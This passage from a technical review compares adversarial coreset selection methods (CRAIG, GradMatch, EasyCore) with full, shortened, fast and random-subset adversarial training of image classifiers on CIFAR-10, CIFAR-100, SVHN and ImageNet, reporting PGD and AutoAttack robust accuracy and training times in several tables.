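| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | 57.37 | 51.54 | 51.38 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 68.89 | 60.42 | 60.64 |
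| JPEG (alters the compressed image) | 76.25 | 71.79 | 72.15 |
| StAdv (shifts pixels sideways) | 19.29 | 37.47 | 35.83 |
| ReColor (changes colours) | 46.35 | 44.04 | 45.83 |

AutoAttack is a stronger standard test than PGD. Under its ℓ∞ version, CRAIG's accuracy is 8.5 points below full training's 68.89%. That 68.89% doesn't quite match the reported average, which would require 66.89% if the other four scores are right, but the drop is more than six points either way. CRAIG is also less accurate than full training under three of the other attacks, but its score is nearly double under StAdv, a spatial attack. Without StAdv, the average would fall by about five points.

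Neither paper explains the jump under StAdv. It may be a real side effect of coreset training or a peculiarity of one weak baseline. The CIFAR-10 results give little support for a general effect, since accuracy under StAdv rises by less than a point with either algorithm, while accuracy under the two AutoAttack tests falls by three to four points. Even full training is weak against the perceptual attacks themselves, averaging 15.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23.33% on ImageNet-12. Coresets lower both figures by one to three points.

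### Why a PGD test can overstate robustness

Robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

PGD uses a fixed step size, so the search can overshoot a peak in the loss or stop short of it. It usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero when the model is very confident and then gives the search little direction. PGD also relies on gradients throughout, so it can fail against a model whose gradients are misleading, even when many adversarial examples exist.

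AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard for robust models, a large study with AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original robustness evaluations it rechecked.

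The size of the overstatement varies a lot. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a one-step method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap for a much larger network, 76.36% against 73.71%.

The PGD scores in the main table are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a few points. The comparison would still hold if the scores for full training and coreset training were overstated equally, but Dolatabadi and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the perceptually trained models, so it is unclear whether they were. Differences of two or three points could shrink, grow or change sign under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

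### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since then

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound now appears to be 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy. This result, the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Amini and colleagues modified the same model to ignore small variations in its internal features and reported 75.28%. However, the modification blocks some of the gradients that attacks rely on, which can make even AutoAttack overestimate robustness. RobustBench lowers the figure to 73.10%, based on an attack that gets around this.

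The highest CIFAR-10 score in the main table, 47.83%, is far below the record, even though it comes from the weaker PGD test. But the record model is much larger than WideResNet-28-10, and it trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. The gap reflects scale more than coreset selection, which aims to use less data.

Models of the same size make a fairer comparison. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast method. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with PGD and a smoother activation function, scored 51.56% under 50-step PGD. Dolatabadi and colleagues' full-training baseline scored 41.39% with the same network size, bound and number of attack steps. Their test also used 10 restarts, which make it somewhat harder but are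 unlikely to account for ten points. The coreset model's 45.23% is therefore an improvement on a weak baseline.

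## Does choosing data carefully beat simpler ways of saving time?

Simpler methods often do better. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' own experiments with ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, a shorter schedule and an attack that needs less computation each gave more accurate models than adversarial coreset selection, without taking longer. Selection also combined well with either method, roughly halving the training time again while lowering clean accuracy by two to four points. In later tests by other groups, carefully chosen subsets did better than random ones in some settings and worse in others.

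### Training for half as long

For the journal paper, Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated their WideResNet-28-10 experiments with half as many epochs and cut the learning rate earlier to match. The table shows the results for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, with coresets of half the data.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, 120 epochs | 86.25 | 45.49 | 2,713 |
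| GradMatch coreset, 120 epochs | 83.47 | 42.16 | 1,364 |
| All data, 60 epochs | 86.79 | 48.86 | 1,024 |
| GradMatch coreset, 60 epochs | 84.28 | 48.98 | 523 |

Training on all the data for 60 epochs beats both 120-epoch runs on all three measures. The likely cause is robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). As adversarial training continues, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but on test images it peaks and then falls. The drop usually starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and stopping training near the peak avoids most of it.

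Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report accuracy for each epoch, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits results from another group. In *Less is More* (2023), Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.06% after 100 epochs and 47.53% after 200.

Robust overfitting makes the 120-epoch baseline easy to match. A better test compares 120 epochs on the coreset with 60 epochs on the full data, because the coreset is half the data and the two runs therefore make about the same number of weight updates. The full-data run finished 3.3 points ahead on clean accuracy and 6.7 points ahead on robust accuracy.

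Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that selection still helps when the training schedule is already short. In the 60-epoch runs, GradMatch halved the time again and kept robust accuracy steady, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Their argument is reasonable, but they leave out the obvious control of training on all the data for 30 epochs, which would take about 512 minutes, almost the same as the coreset run. Without that control, it is unclear whether selection did better than shortening the schedule again would have.

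The 60-epoch run on all the data took a quarter less time than the expected 1,357 minutes (half of 2,713), so the two sets of runs may have used different machines or software. If it had taken 1,357 minutes, it would only have tied with the 120-epoch coreset run on time, but it would still have been well ahead on accuracy.

Selection looks better on SVHN, where the coreset holds 30% of the data and the training uses an ℓ2 bound.

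| Training on SVHN | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All data, 120 epochs | 45.25 | 2,714 |
| GradMatch coreset, 120 epochs | 45.47 | 874 |
| All data, 60 epochs | 47.69 | 1,431 |
| GradMatch coreset, 60 epochs | 47.88 | 394 |
| CRAIG coreset, 60 epochs | 48.91 | 361 |

The 120-epoch coreset run is faster than 60 epochs on all the data, but its robust accuracy is about two points lower. On the short schedule, coreset selection makes training 3.6 to 4 times faster with no loss of robust accuracy. Using 30% of the data can make training at most 3.3 times faster, so some of the saving probably comes from epochs that the schedule seems to skip after the warm start. The matching control would be about 16 epochs on all the data.

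### Picking images at random

Choosing a random subset takes almost no computation, whereas adversarial coreset selection requires attacking every image in the training set. Careful selection is therefore worth doing only if it produces a better model than random selection does.

Dolatabadi and colleagues report that it does. Using TRADES on CIFAR-10, they found that GradMatch gave a lower robust error than random selection at every subset size they tried. They plot robust error but not clean accuracy, and report the comparison only for this objective and dataset.

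Neither paper specifies whether the random subsets stayed fixed during training, which could matter a lot. With a fixed random half, the model never trains on the rest of the data. Drawing a new random half every epoch would soon cover the whole dataset, and would be much like training on all the data for half as long, which did so well in the previous comparison.

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this in more detail in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. They trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They compared their selection method, EasyCore, with random subsets and with two versions of adversarial CRAIG. Both versions start from a coreset chosen with a model that had 30 epochs of full TRADES training. One keeps that coreset for the next 100 epochs of training, and the other chooses a new one every 20 epochs,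 much as the Melbourne method does.

Ramesh and colleagues report the random and CRAIG results separately, but EasyCore has the same scores in both sets of results, so they should be comparable. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Dataset and share kept | Random (%) | CRAIG, chosen once (%) | CRAIG, renewed (%) | EasyCore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 23.83 | 26.18 | 30.74 | 28.41 |
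| CIFAR-10, 20% | 36.27 | 36.05 | 40.26 | 38.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 42.46 | 41.58 | 44.24 | 44.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 46.27 | 44.27 | 45.98 | 48.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 7.04 | 5.54 | 7.81 | 11.94 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 14.05 | 10.27 | 12.66 | 19.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 19.15 | 13.45 | 15.70 | 23.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 22.40 | 15.52 | 17.51 | 25.53 |

On CIFAR-10, renewed CRAIG beats random selection by seven points when the subset is tiny, but the lead shrinks as the subset grows and disappears at 60%. Random subsets also give better clean accuracy at the two larger sizes, by 1.7 and 3.3 points. On CIFAR-100, random selection is more robust at every size except 5%, and at 60% it leads by almost five points. The Melbourne experiments keep 30% to 50% of the data. In that range, renewed CRAIG has a modest advantage on CIFAR-10 and a clear disadvantage on CIFAR-100 in this comparison.

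There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Ramesh and colleagues were promoting a rival method, tested CRAIG but not GradMatch, and did not report how much CRAIG's results varied between runs. They also turned off the warm start, which Dolatabadi and colleagues found helpful. This probably lowered CRAIG's scores, but it matters less for the comparison with random subsets, which had no warm start either.

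The weakness may not be specific to adversarial training. Ramesh and colleagues found that in ordinary training on CIFAR-100, CRAIG gave lower clean accuracy than random subsets at all four subset sizes, though the difference at 60% was tiny.

Random selection still loses a good deal of accuracy. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined it with fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They dropped part of the data once, early in training, and trained 30 models for each setting. They also tried dropping equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images.

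| Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.68 | 44.59 | 30.2 |
| 80%, random | 73.26 | 39.63 | 25.6 |
| 80%, by loss | 70.71 | 37.84 | 26.4 |
| 40%, random | 64.04 | 33.54 | 16.0 |
| 40%, by loss | 50.64 | 25.32 | 16.6 |

Dropping even a random fifth of the images lowers robust accuracy by five points and saves less than five minutes. Choosing images by their loss works even worse, especially when most of the data is removed. This is weak evidence about CRAIG or GradMatch, which use gradients and choose again as the model changes, but it shows that a plausible selection rule can do much worse than random selection.

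### Using a cheaper attack

Fast adversarial training, which replaces the multi-step attack with one FGSM step, is harder to beat. Dolatabadi and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both on the full dataset and on coresets of half the data. The last row of the table is their main ℓ∞ result for the same network.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
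| Fast, all data | 86.20 | 47.54 | 31.1 |
| Fast, CRAIG coreset | 82.56 | 47.77 | 16.7 |
| Fast, GradMatch coreset | 82.53 | 47.88 | 16.4 |
| 10-step PGD, GradMatch coreset | 80.67 | 45.23 | 148.0 |

Fast training on all the data takes about a fifth as long as PGD training on the coreset, and its clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher and its robust accuracy 2.3 points higher. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the fast runs lasted 60 epochs instead of 120 and started with a learning rate ten times higher. Fast training for 120 epochs would still take only about 62 minutes, so the time advantage doesn't depend on the shorter schedule. The accuracy advantage might depend on it, because the longer PGD runs had more time to overfit.

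Models produced by fast training may also be less robust than their reported accuracy suggests. One-step training can produce models that do well against PGD but much worse against AutoAttack, as with the WideResNet described earlier. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for these runs.

Adding selection to fast training saves nearly 15 minutes and lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points, while robust accuracy barely changes. This supports the claim that the two methods are compatible. This experiment also lacks a run on all the data with half the epochs. Wong and colleagues had already cut fast training to six minutes by other means, though on different hardware.

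Dolatabadi and colleagues also argue for selection on the grounds that it preserves the character of the original objective. They trained models at a bound of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD attacks of various strengths. The coreset model's accuracy followed that of the model trained with full PGD more closely than the fast-trained model's did.

The coreset model's closeness to full PGD training may help someone predict how a full run would turn out, for example when comparing settings, but it is a weaker reason to prefer the coreset model. At 8/255, full PGD training scored 41.39% in the main results, lower than both coreset and fast training. If the models in the plot are similar to those, the coreset model is closer to full training at that strength because it is less robust than the fast one.

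Their more important argument is that single-step methods work only for ℓ∞ bounds, but later work weakened it. In *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (2022), Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi used only single-step attacks to train models against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alterations together (an ℓ1 bound limits the total size of the changes to all pixels). By changing the training objective, they matched or improved on the worst-case accuracy of earlier multi-step methods. The argument remains stronger for perceptual adversarial training.

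A faster attack can also use more than one step. Li and colleagues tested Bullet-Train, which varies the computation used on each training image depending on how the model currently handles it. They compared it with an adversarial version of GradMatch, using TRADES and a ResNet-18. The coresets contained 30% of CIFAR-10 and 50% of CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Speed-up |
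|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full | 82.73 | 49.06 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Bullet-Train | 84.60 | 47.93 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GradMatch | 75.67 | 42.19 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 77.57 | 41.94 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 55.85 | 23.39 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Bullet-Train | 59.43 | 23.85 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, GradMatch | 51.03 | 20.42 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, both | 52.98 | 20.17 | 3.7 |

On CIFAR-100, Bullet-Train is faster than GradMatch and more accurate on both measures. On CIFAR-10, GradMatch is faster but loses nearly six more points under AutoAttack. Combining the two is much faster and loses little more robust accuracy, so selection is most useful here to someone who needs more speed than Bullet-Train alone provides.

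### What later selection methods found

Li and colleagues used a version of GradMatch that is close to the Melbourne method, so their study is a useful check on that method. On CIFAR-10, GradMatch loses seven points of both clean and AutoAttack accuracy compared with training on all the data. These results don't support the paper's summary, which describes the accuracy as similar or superior.

Their results also help show whether PGD tests understate the damage from coreset training, which the Melbourne experiments left open. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, GradMatch loses 5.9 points under PGD and 6.9 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it loses 2.8 and 3.0. In these experiments, PGD understates the loss by a point or less.

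Li and colleagues also found that coreset training benefits from more epochs. Going from 100 to 200 raised GradMatch's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.19% to 43.63%, while full training got worse, so the gap between them shrank from 6.9 points to 3.9. With a speed-up of 2.75, selection compares fairly well with 200 epochs of full training, but it takes as long as 73 epochs on all the data. Training on all the data for 100 epochs takes about 37% longer and gives 5.4 points more robust accuracy and seven points more clean accuracy.

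Li and colleagues also tried a selection rule adapted from the GLISTER algorithm. It searches for a subset that trains a model to do well on adversarial examples from a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly faster than GradMatch and about as accurate, with 77.62% clean accuracy and 41.61% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues criticised Kaufmann and colleagues' method for performing worse than random selection, but their own results tables don't include random subsets.

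In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work on adversarial contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent images in a way that resists attack, so that others can later adapt the network to a particular task. They also choose images for their effect on a validation set, but without labels. CRAIG and GradMatch, as Dolatabadi and colleagues use them, need labels to compute the loss.

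Xu and colleagues measure how far an attack can move a network's representation of an image. Their method looks for training images that reduce this distance on the validation set:

1. Split the training data into batches and compute the gradient of the training loss for each.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack distance on the validation set.
3. Add the batch whose gradient has the largest inner product with the validation gradient.
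4. Update the model with that batch, recompute the validation gradient and repeat until the coreset is full.

GradMatch also uses inner products, but to reproduce the total training gradient, whereas Xu and colleagues aim directly for robustness. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, adapted them to CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another set of photographs) and tested them with AutoAttack. Their coresets always gave higher robust accuracy than random subsets, and training was up to four times faster than on all the data. This is good evidence that careful selection can beat random selection, although for a different selection rule and a different kind of training. They also prove a guarantee for the greedy search, but it is loose because the permitted shortfall grows with the coreset's size.

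EasyCore is much simpler. Ramesh and colleagues train one model for $N$ epochs and give each image a score for how hard it is to learn:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_t,x,y)\big\|_2$$

EasyCore scores each image by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its pixels, averaged over training epochs. It keeps the images with the lowest scores, which tend to be typical examples of their class, and never changes the selection. The reasoning is that hard images lie close to the boundary between classes and force the model to bend that boundary around them, which makes other images easier to attack.

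In the CIFAR comparison above, EasyCore beats random selection at every subset size. Renewed CRAIG is more robust on the two smaller CIFAR-10 subsets, but EasyCore is more robust on all the others, by four to eight points on CIFAR-100. EasyCore also trains faster because it doesn't select data during training. Renewed CRAIG takes about twice as long with 5% of the data, but the difference is only 8% with 60% of the data. These times exclude the preliminary training that both methods need. EasyCore's preliminary run may be easier to justify because its scores transfer fairly well between networks, so one run could be used for many models.

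EasyCore's choice of easy images seems to explain its good results better than its fixed coreset does. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that fixing the coreset helps because hard images can return each time CRAIG selects a new coreset. But in all eight of their comparisons, CRAIG was less robust with a fixed coreset than with a renewed one.

Kaufmann and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10. Dropping the images with the lowest loss severely reduced both clean and robust accuracy, while dropping those with the highest loss mainly hurt clean accuracy. Unlike EasyCore, their method of keeping the easy images did slightly worse than random selection. This may be because they judged difficulty by the loss at a single early epoch, which is noisier than an average over a whole training run.

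EasyCore's advantage is less consistent on larger images. Ramesh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, keeping the same number of images from each class. With 5% of the data, EasyCore reached 22.36% robust accuracy, compared with 19.16% for random selection. With 20%, EasyCore reached 43.66% and random selection 41.78%. With 40%, random selection was ahead, at 52.76% compared with 51.66%.
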